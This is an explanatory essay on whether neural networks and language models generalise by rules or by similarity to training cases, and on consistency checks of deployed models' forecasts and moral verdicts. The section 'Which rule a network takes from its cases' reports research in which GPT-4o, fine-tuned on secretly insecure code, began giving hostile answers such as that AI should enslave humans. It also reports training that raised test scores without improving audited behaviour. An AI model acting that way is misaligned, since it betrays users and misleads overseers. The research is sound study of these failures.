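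Hahn and Chater propose looking at how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. The match can be strict, so that the item either meets a condition or doesn't, or partial, so that the item matches to some degree. The stored information can be more abstract than the new item or equally detailed.

| | Stored information leaves out details | Stored information is as detailed as the new item |
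|---|---|---|
| Strict match | rule: "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" | memory bank that recognises only exact repeats |
| Partial match | prototype: "it has most of the typical features of a dog" | similarity: "it is most like a past animal that was a dog" |

They require stored representations for reasoning by similarity as well as for reasoning by rules. Otherwise, we would have to say that water reasons by similarity when similar rocks make similar splashes. A trained network keeps its weights, not a list of its training cases, so it may not reason by rules or by similarity in their sense. Changing the training cases can show whether a network's answers match those of a system that uses rules or one that uses similar cases, but it can't show what the network has stored.

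### How one learner can do both

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argues that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum. He showed eight people a few numbers from an unknown concept and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to numbers further from those four.

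Tenenbaum reproduced all three patterns with one Bayesian learner, which considers 5,083 concepts, such as "even numbers" and "numbers from 16 to 23". If a concept has *s* members and someone picks *n* examples from it at random, the probability of getting those examples is 1/*s*^*n*. Each new example that fits both a small concept and a large one therefore makes the small one more probable relative to the large one. To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that include it.

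There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so one example supports "powers of two" about eight times as strongly as "even numbers", and four examples support it about 4,800 times as strongly. A single concept then has most of the probability, and the learner seems to apply a rule. The smallest interval containing 16, 23, 19 and 20 has eight members, and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so these four examples support the smaller interval only 2.4 times as strongly. Many overlapping intervals keep some probability, and fewer of them include more distant numbers, so the ratings fall gradually. The full learner's predictions explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version based only on similarity and 47% for one based only on rules.

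Rule-like answers after training on one set of cases don't show that a system always learns rules. Those cases may have favoured one rule much more than any other, so we need to see what the system does after training on different cases.

### Leaving out a square of sums

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues removed training cases to see how transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, do arithmetic. They took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After fine-tuning on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, the model got all the others right.

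Hu and colleagues then left out every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. This removed only 441 sums, and each number still appeared in many others. The new model did well near the edges of the missing square but failed in the middle. A similar failure appeared wherever they put a square of this size or larger. It did not appear when the square was only ten wide, presumably because every missing sum then had close neighbours in the training set. The usual random test set would presumably miss the failure for the same reason.

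The model can't have been copying the answer to the nearest sum, because the answer to 50 + 51 is wrong for 50 + 50. It must have combined nearby answers, for example by averaging 99 and 101. The 9,559 remaining sums fit addition, but they also fit a quus-like function that differs from addition only inside the square. The hole shows that the model didn't learn addition, but a short rule might still fit its answers.

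Hu and colleagues also trained models to write out each sum digit by digit before answering, and the holes became triangles. A model could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column. The training sums never included that step, because the missing square contained every sum with 4 + 4 in the tens column. Many training sums had 4 + 4 in the units column, but nothing is ever carried into that column.

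They conclude that these models were still relying on cases. But they define rule-based reasoning as reasoning from a finite set of basic steps that a training set of reasonable size can cover. Column addition needs only 200 such steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. By that definition, the models seem to have learned the rule for adding columns but not all of the steps it needs.

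Giving the model an explicit rule worked better. Hu and colleagues put a short addition program in the prompt and trained models to quote and follow each line. After training on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it had learned to write out the digits without the program. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right after training on only 100 examples.

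All these models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what networks can do now. The experiment does show that a network can get full marks on a random test without having learned the rule. Even finding a rule inside a network may not be enough to predict how it will generalise. Earlier work had found that small transformers can learn to add on a clock face by treating numbers as angles. When Hu and colleagues removed some cases from the training data in the same setting, the model still did much worse on those cases than on the ones it had seen.

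### Adding cases that a rule makes redundant

We can also add cases that shouldn't matter, instead of removing cases. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, illustrate this using coloured shapes with invented names. Green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner sees some examples and then has to name a green circle.

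| Training cases | Answer by the simplest rule | Answer by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | unclear, since colour and shape both fit | tie |
| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | tie |

The third set adds a purple circle to the second. A learner that uses the colour rule would already call the purple circle a fep, so adding it should not change the learner's answer about the green circle. For a learner that uses similarity, the green circle now resembles a dax in colour and a fep in shape. The loss of accuracy between the second set and the third therefore measures exemplar-based generalisation. The first set shows whether the learner learns one feature more easily than the other.

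Dasgupta and colleagues tried this with a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In place of shape, they used whether a review contained the word "film", which is equally common in both kinds. The test reviews all contained the word and expressed the same sentiment. A network that had never seen the word classified 84% of them correctly. When they trained a network on data in which half of the reviews with the opposite sentiment contained "film", accuracy fell to 30.1%, which is worse than guessing, so the network was following the word more often than the sentiment. The word was also easier to learn than the sentiment, which explains part of the fall.

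In photographs of faces, accuracy still fell after the researchers allowed for such differences. In one comparison, adding photographs of blond women to the training data made networks worse at applying the rule to blond men, even though the added photographs fitted it. The networks recognised 60% of blond men as male with those photographs and 75% without them.

Another explanation for the fall is that the added cases create a correlation between the two features, and networks are sensitive to correlations. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this with a training set that has the same correlation but causes no such fall. But by their own definitions, an eighth of that set consists of the combination they test. Such cases would help any learner, so the comparison doesn't rule out the correlation as the cause.

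### Learning from weights and from prompts

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the same kind of test to transformers. They compared cases that a model had learned in training with cases that it saw only in its prompt. Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule completely when they had learned the cases in training, but when the cases were in the prompt, they chose the two competing labels equally often, as expected if they were generalising by similarity.

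A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when the cases were in its prompt. Versions with seven billion and one billion weights did so less, and the smallest effectively relied on similarity alone. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow rules from the prompt by training it on problems that required this. They suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure to have the same effect on large models.

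Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that large models can fail to reverse a relation they have just learned through fine-tuning, or to draw a simple logical conclusion from it. Models given the same information in their prompt can do better. In these tests, then, models generalise more broadly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite in small transformers, though on different tasks. Lampinen and colleagues improved the fine-tuned models by including in the training data inferences that a model had drawn from its prompt.

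The result can also depend on when training stops. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that learn to continue sequences generated by a set of random processes. When the training set contains an intermediate number of processes, a model can first learn a method that also works for new processes. With more training, it moves towards identifying which training process produced the sequence and continuing it accordingly.

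We know much less about how the leading language models generalise from the bulk of their training data, because testing this properly means changing that data and repeating very expensive training. For that reason, Chan and colleagues left out this part of the test for their large models. *LECAT* (November 2026) still described how language models acquire and generalise knowledge of categories as underexplored.

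### Repeating a word nine times

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks did not explain why these abilities go together. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they met this challenge with a transformer trained on many small invented languages. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. Each prompt contains examples from one language and a new phrase to interpret, so the model has to work out what the words mean from the examples.

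In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested this model on operations slightly different from those in its training. All the training operations produced between two and eight discs. The model couldn't learn a word that repeats a disc nine times, or one that leaves a single disc unchanged. It failed even when the prompt already contained the phrase with its meaning and the model only had to copy the answer.

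A short rule, "repeat the disc as often as the word requires, if that is between two and eight times", could also account for these failures, but two other results look more like dependence on familiar cases. Accuracy fell within this range as the outputs got longer, and longer outputs were rarer in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new model without any operations that produce four discs, and it couldn't reliably handle four, although its training data covered shorter and longer outputs.

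They also varied details that no rule of these languages depends on. For one type of phrase, the model gave the right answer 16% of the time when the colour it had to generalise to was yellow, and between 38% and 62% of the time for the other five colours. Putting the examples in a different order raised the figure for yellow to 41%. These results exclude every rule that treats all colours alike and ignores the order of the examples, including the intended rule.

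Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had learned three and five repetitions would have no difficulty with four, but they didn't test anyone. They also point out that perfect answers wouldn't have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A system could understand every sentence of a four-sentence language by storing them as a list, but the list wouldn't explain why the system never understands some of the sentences without the others. The lender's eight-unit network, which stores each answer separately, has the same limitation.

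### Memorisers that seem to learn abstractions

A network's successes are harder to interpret, because a system that only memorises may produce the same results. To study how GPT-2 learns verbs, Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning compared the words it predicts after each one. GPT-2 was already treating verbs such as "give" and "sell" differently from verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish between verbs of the same class. A simple program that counted words learned these distinctions in the reverse order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first.

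Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a pure memoriser can learn in the same order. Their learners keep a separate record for each verb, so nothing they learn about "give" affects "sell". After seeing *n* words in the company of a verb, one of these learners estimates the probability of any particular word as

(count + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

where "count" is how often that word has appeared with the verb, *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary (here 1,000), and *k* controls how cautious the learner is. After ten words, a learner with *k* = 0.001 gives a word it has seen once a probability of 9%, and a word it hasn't seen 0.009%. With *k* = 1, the figures are 0.2% and 0.1%.

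The less cautious learner soon treats "give" and "sell" very differently, just because it has seen them with different words. The cautious learner treats all verbs nearly the same at first. Small differences then build up, and these are larger between classes than within them because verbs of the same class do occur with similar words. With *k* at 0.1 or below, differences within a class came first in at least 98% of runs. With *k* = 1, differences between classes came first in 70% of runs and second in 17%.

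This result is partly due to how Jian and Manning measured the differences. They counted a difference between classes whenever verbs were consistently further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances were, but they counted a difference within a class only if it reached a fixed size.

The order of learning is therefore not good evidence that GPT-2 learns abstractions first, but Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that it merely memorises. Their learners know nothing about verbs they have never seen, so they can't imitate the generalisation to new cases that the other experiments test. Still, the result means that before inferring a rule from rule-like behaviour, we have to show that memorisers would behave differently. Trying one memoriser isn't enough, because its settings can decide the outcome. Jian and Manning compared GPT-2 with one, but a different setting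 for that memoriser would have reversed the result. Dasgupta and colleagues made a stronger comparison by varying the settings of a similarity-based method and of a method that fits weighted sums, and checking that their measure distinguished the two.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether knowledge of individual words and knowledge of classes are separate in a network. What "give" has in common with "sell" helps distinguish it from "go", so learning about the word involves learning about its class.

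### A rule and its exceptions in one network

A learner can even learn a rule through similarity to stored cases. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a learner for which most training cases follow a rule and the rest have random labels. The rule depends on whether a weighted sum of the features is positive, much like the lender's single node. The learner isn't told which labels are random. It has to apply the rule to new cases and remember the random labels, which stand for facts such as the past tense of "go".

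A single node can't both follow the rule and fit the random labels well. If it has exactly the right weights for the rule, it will get about half of the random labels wrong, and changing the weights to fit those labels makes it worse at the rule. Farné and colleagues show that a kernel method, which is equivalent to a certain kind of extremely wide network, can do much better. It classifies a new case by comparing it with every training case and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight.

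One suitable measure of similarity is

*aρ* + *bρ*²

where *ρ* measures how far the features of two cases agree, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The value of *ρ* is about 1 for a case compared with itself. For two unrelated cases with 10,000 features, it is typically about 0.01 in size, so *ρ*² is about 0.0001. Adding up the *aρ* terms over all the training cases gives a single weighted sum of the new case's features, which can express the rule. The *bρ*² term is about 10,000 times larger for a case compared with itself than for two unrelated cases. It can therefore store the label of one training case with almost no effect on other answers.

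The balance between *a* and *b* determines how well the method classifies new cases and remembers random labels. In one example, 10% of the labels were random and there were about 2.2 training cases per feature. The best-balanced kernel remembered every random label and got 20.8% of new cases wrong, while an ideal learner would have got 20.1% wrong. With much more data, each fourfold increase in the number of training cases roughly halves the kernel's errors on new cases.

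By Hahn and Chater's criteria, this method uses similarity, because it makes partial comparisons with equally detailed cases. Yet its answers to new cases approach those of a rule that fits on one line when there are few features. Evidence that a network relies on its training cases is therefore not evidence against a stateable rule that predicts its answers.

The choice of test cases also matters. About half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so a learner that remembers all its training labels breaks the rule on about 5% of the training cases. Testing it only on new cases will not reveal these exceptions.

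Farné and colleagues tried something similar with real images. The network had to tell cats from dogs and remember random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They trained it, froze everything except its last step, and refitted that step in different ways. With a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs also remembered the label of every car. But all the randomly labelled pictures were cars, so the network could keep them apart from the animals. It would be harder to remember that one particular cat is labelled a dog.

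### Which rule a network takes from its cases

When the training cases fit several rules, we can also ask which one the network applies to new situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, compared with none of the original model's answers.

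A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples didn't become hostile. "Write insecure code" describes the assistant's behaviour equally well in both sets, so that rule alone can't explain why the two models differ. The reason for writing the code differs, since the assistant harms a user who trusts it in the first set and does what the user wants in the second.

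The results fit the idea that the first model learned to act against people and the second learned to help them, but as a rule this is still weak. About 80% of the first model's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so predicting any single answer from "act against people" would usually be wrong. A fair test would be to write down the supposed rule, change the training examples in a new way, and use the rule to predict what the next model will do.

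Developers face the same problem when they want a model to learn good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on cases like those in a particular test improved the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model instead to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

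The first result resembles the result with the sums. A model can do well on test cases that have close neighbours in its training data and still not have learned what its developers wanted to teach. The success of the advice training is better evidence of broad learning, because advising someone else is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. But it doesn't show that the model acts on the principles in the constitution. The model may have learned a general tendency to behave well that agrees with those principles in most cases. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need dilemmas in which the constitution requires one action and an ordinary well-meaning assistant would choose another.

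## Consistency checks on deployed models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different cases, but they can ask it as many questions as they can afford. Even without a candidate rule to test, they can choose a property that every acceptable rule for the task would have and look for answers that violate it.

### Checks that need no candidate rule

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on application letters. We may have no idea what rule it follows, but we would expect an acceptable rule to have these properties:

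- It treats equivalent cases alike. Two letters that state the same facts in different words get the same answer.
- It respects negation. If the probability that an applicant will repay is 80%, the probability that she won't is 20%.
- It moves in one direction as a factor grows. Another past default never turns a refusal into an approval.

If the model keeps approving one letter and refusing another that states the same facts, it isn't following any rule that depends only on those facts, however long or strange. One pair of letters can therefore exclude every rule of that kind, though a rule that also depends on how politely the applicant writes could still produce both answers.

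Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a model can pass while ignoring its input. A model that rejects every applicant treats equivalent letters alike and never favours an applicant for having defaulted. A model that gives 50% for both repayment and default also passes the negation check, because the two probabilities sum to 100%.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

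*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such checks to find mistakes where nobody knows the right answer. No human can reliably correct a top chess engine's evaluation of a position, but a beginner can see that a position is worth the same after the two players swap colours. If the engine evaluates the two positions differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

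The engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). It ran without randomness, so none of the differences below are noise.

| Two positions that should score the same | Pairs or sets tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
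| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Players swap colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

These results exclude every exactly symmetrical rule for scoring positions, but not a symmetrical rule that is nearly always right to within half a point. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Language models did far worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded, about events years ahead. The researchers scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. A negation violation is strong if the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

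| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts such as sports records move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To see how much of this was noise, they asked the identical question four times. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase check.

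Their bail experiment is closest to the lending example. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each, all clearly better or worse than the original. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. A rule under which a worse record never helps could not produce those answers. Fluri and colleagues suggest that violations were rarer here because each suspect had only a few features, which makes it easier for a model to apply a simple rule.

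### Betting against a forecaster

A follow-up by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, has ten checks based on the laws of probability. One of them concerns the probability that two events, *P* and *Q*, both happen:

max(Pr(*P*) + Pr(*Q*) − 1, 0) ≤ Pr(*P* and *Q*) ≤ min(Pr(*P*), Pr(*Q*))

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a central bank will cut interest rates this year and a 60% probability that unemployment will rise. To be consistent, its probability that both will happen must be between 30% and 60%. It can't be above 60% because both events can't be more likely than unemployment rising alone. It can't be below 30% because the chance that at least one event doesn't happen is at most 30% plus 40%, or 70%. An answer of 45% is therefore consistent and an answer of 20% is not, regardless of what happens in the economy.

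A forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next hasn't made a serious mistake, so the checks need some tolerance. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as prices at which it will take bets, and calculate how much profit a clever gambler could guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

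When *a* and *b* add up to 1, the expression in brackets is also 1 and the profit is zero. The profit is about 0.0001 for 50% and 51%, about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%. The last two pairs both miss 100% by ten percentage points, but the error matters more for 89% and 1%, because the model has in effect assigned both an 11% chance and a 1% chance to the event not happening.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if the profit is at least 0.01. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 24% of the checks on "*P* and *Q*" for questions from forecasting websites. The threshold ignores small discrepancies, but a model whose answers to the same question vary by ten percentage points would still fail often through noise alone. A tester therefore also has to repeat identical questions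 to measure that variation.

The betting approach rests on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities is consistent with the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the theorem to check every implication of those laws at once, instead of ten chosen ones. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model has a stateable rule, because coherent probabilities can be as irregular as a table of coin flips.

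### Probability checks on current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on problems in which they first have to infer something from evidence. In one problem, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the reports. In separate conversations, it answers questions whose correct answers are these:

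- The Gazette is careful: 25.8%.
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful: 11.4%.
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless: 37.4%.
- The plant will close: 30.7%.

The last figure follows from the others, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model can get all of these numbers wrong and still pass if its direct answer about the plant matches the sum calculated from its other answers. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

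Potash also separated noise from real inconsistency by asking some questions in three wordings. Suppose the gaps for one question are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. They average 0.4 and vary little, so the model is inconsistent whichever wording we use. If the gaps are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, and the model is only unstable across wordings. An average of three noisy numbers still contains some noise, so Potash squares the averages, takes their mean over all the questions, and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings. The square root of the result is the persistent gap.

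| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | no |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | yes |

(The persistent gap can exceed the average one because squaring gives more weight to large gaps, and because it comes from a smaller set of questions.)

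GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging repeated answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency and leave Gemini's. The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly perfect on the simplest problems, where the text stated every number. The largest gaps came from problems that linked several claims and described the evidence in words such as "usually". This suggests that the models largely obey this law of probability when they can calculate the probabilities, but that some break it when they have to judge them.

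Results also depend heavily on the kind of check. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did extremely well at giving an outcome at least as much probability as any outcome that implies it. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A when tested in English, but 29.2% of its answers to another set of questions moved in the wrong direction as some quantity increased. A tester should compare such reversals with the model's noise floor before counting them as inconsistencies, because noise alone will put two nearly equal correct answers in the wrong order almost half the time.

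Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, applied a suite of such tests to 12 models that had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. In the negation test, "dog" should be an acceptable continuation of exactly one of the phrases "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". Suppose a model's probabilities imply that "dog" is acceptable with probability 0.9 after the first phrase and 0.8 after the second. The probability that it is acceptable after exactly one of them is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The model fails because this is lower than the 0.5 that two coin flips would give.

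The models beat the coin flips in only 16% to 23% of the negation examples. In another test, a model that accepts "dog" should also accept "mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model did better than chance on 80% of these examples and the largest on only 45%. Richardson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean larger models are worse reasoners. The tests measure which words are likely to come next, and larger models may simply be better at predicting what people write, which includes sentences like "a golden retriever is not a dog for a small flat".

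### Moral judgements

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then made a total of 129,156 judgements about who was at fault.

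| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| New point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Same story, but the model must explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Same story, with the instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |

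The last two rows come from a smaller experiment with 100 of the original stories.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the noise floor at 8.3% on average and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond it. But their noise figure counts a dilemma if any one of three identical runs gave a different verdict, whereas they count a flip only when a single new verdict differs from the majority of those three. If a model's verdict varies between two options, rerunning the unchanged dilemma once would produce only a third to two-thirds as many flips as the noise figure suggests, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect beyond noise. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed, which is far too often to be noise by either measure.

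A rewrite was most likely to flip a model's verdict on dilemmas where the model disagreed with itself. The study's abstract reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. The main text reports 0.23 to 0.49, from an analysis where the verdicts used to measure self-consistency were separate from the verdict used to count flips.

Rewording had even larger effects in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026). They placed nine models in three invented jobs. In one, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers worded each story five ways without changing the facts, at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. With 100 runs each, noise would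 rarely account for more than 15 or 20 points.

As the stakes rose, the same models' recommendations mostly did not move in the wrong direction, with substantial reversals in only five of the 27 combinations of model and story. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the plan 96% of the time to 2% as its price rose. However, Libert and colleagues averaged over the five wordings before checking for reversals, so they could have missed a reversal within a single wording. A model that ignored the stakes would also have passed.

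A model should treat cases alike only if they are alike in the ways that matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, after averaging over three ways of asking, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. The 132 people in their survey also shifted, by 8 to 12 points on average. A tester who assumed that family ties are irrelevant would have called these shifts inconsistent in both people and models.

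### What a changed answer can mean

A model can violate a consistency check and still follow a rule, as one of Potash's problems shows. The problem gave the models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. Technicians had used slow charging more often on one line than on the other. The models had to estimate the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The right answer, which allows for the difference between the lines, is 0.605. DeepSeek's answers to the other questions also imply 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735.

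This is exactly 132/196, the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. DeepSeek's answer failed the consistency check but still had a pattern, since it fitted a very short rule, "use the overall rate among slowly charged batteries". That rule was wrong for the question, and DeepSeek answered the other battery problems consistently.

Changes in point of view are harder to interpret. Suppose a model blames the narrator of a story but stops blaming her when someone rewrites it in the third person. Point of view may be a feature that the model uses, but there are other explanations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the instructions to each version, and they accept that a rewrite can subtly change morally relevant facts. In one of their examples, "my ex" became "their partner". Further variants could separate the possibilities:

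| Explanation | Ask both versions 20 times | Original story, new instructions | Five careful third-person versions, old instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | same mix of verdicts | same mix | same mix |
| Point of view | verdicts differ | old verdict | new verdict each time |
| Instructions | verdicts differ | new verdict | old verdict each time |
| A fact changed in rewriting | verdicts differ | old verdict | old verdict each time |
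| Exact wording | verdicts differ | old verdict | some of each |

If point of view is the cause, the tester can add it to her vocabulary and try again. A rule such as "blame people less if someone else tells their story" is stateable, even if it may be a bad rule for a moral adviser. There is some evidence of such a pattern, since the point-of-view changes tended to move blame from one person to everyone or no one, while the surface edits changed verdicts in both directions about equally.

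A rule of this kind also has to explain why about three-quarters of the verdicts didn't change. A weighted sum, like the one in the single-node lending network, could explain this. If a change of point of view adds a fixed amount to the sum, it will alter only verdicts that were already close to the pass mark. Noise alters the same verdicts, which would explain why a model's disagreement with itself predicts its flips.

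Libert and colleagues leave open whether their models have a hidden policy that wording distorts, or no policy beyond their reactions to each wording. Their design could help to decide. If each wording shifts a model's log-odds of acting by a fixed amount, then five numbers for the stakes and four for the differences between wordings should predict all 25 rates. Accurate predictions would point to a simple policy with a wording effect added. If the predictions fail badly, stakes and wording interact, and the tester has to look for further features.

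### Training for consistency

A developer can also train a model to pass consistency checks. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any training that rewards a model for responding similarly to related inputs, without giving it the right answers. A model that gave the same answer to every input would earn the full reward. Developers have ways to prevent this, but it shows that a model can earn a high reward without following a sensible rule.

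Such training makes a pass less informative. Suppose a model that follows a general rule passes a test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely if the model follows a rule as if it doesn't. If training on the same kind of test raises the 5% to 90%, a pass is only 1.06 times as likely, and so is almost no evidence that the model follows a rule.

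In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then judged which was better in each pair. Training reinforced the winning arguments. It didn't directly reward stable verdicts, but the model became more decisive and its verdicts more stable.

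| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As a judge, changes its preference when two arguments swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

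The first and last rows are the most informative because both test whether the order of two items matters, using the same trained weights. If the model had learned a general rule to ignore order, both figures should have fallen. Instead, it became more consistent when giving moral verdicts and less consistent when comparing arguments. The researchers trained only one small model this way, apart from two variations on the method, so other models might behave differently.

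De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also achieved a low flip rate without training. With four selected examples in the prompt, the original model's verdicts flipped in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

Improving a model's results on one check often fails to improve them on others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model whose training made its forecasts more accurate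 and reduced its violations on most of the same checks, but made it worse at negation.

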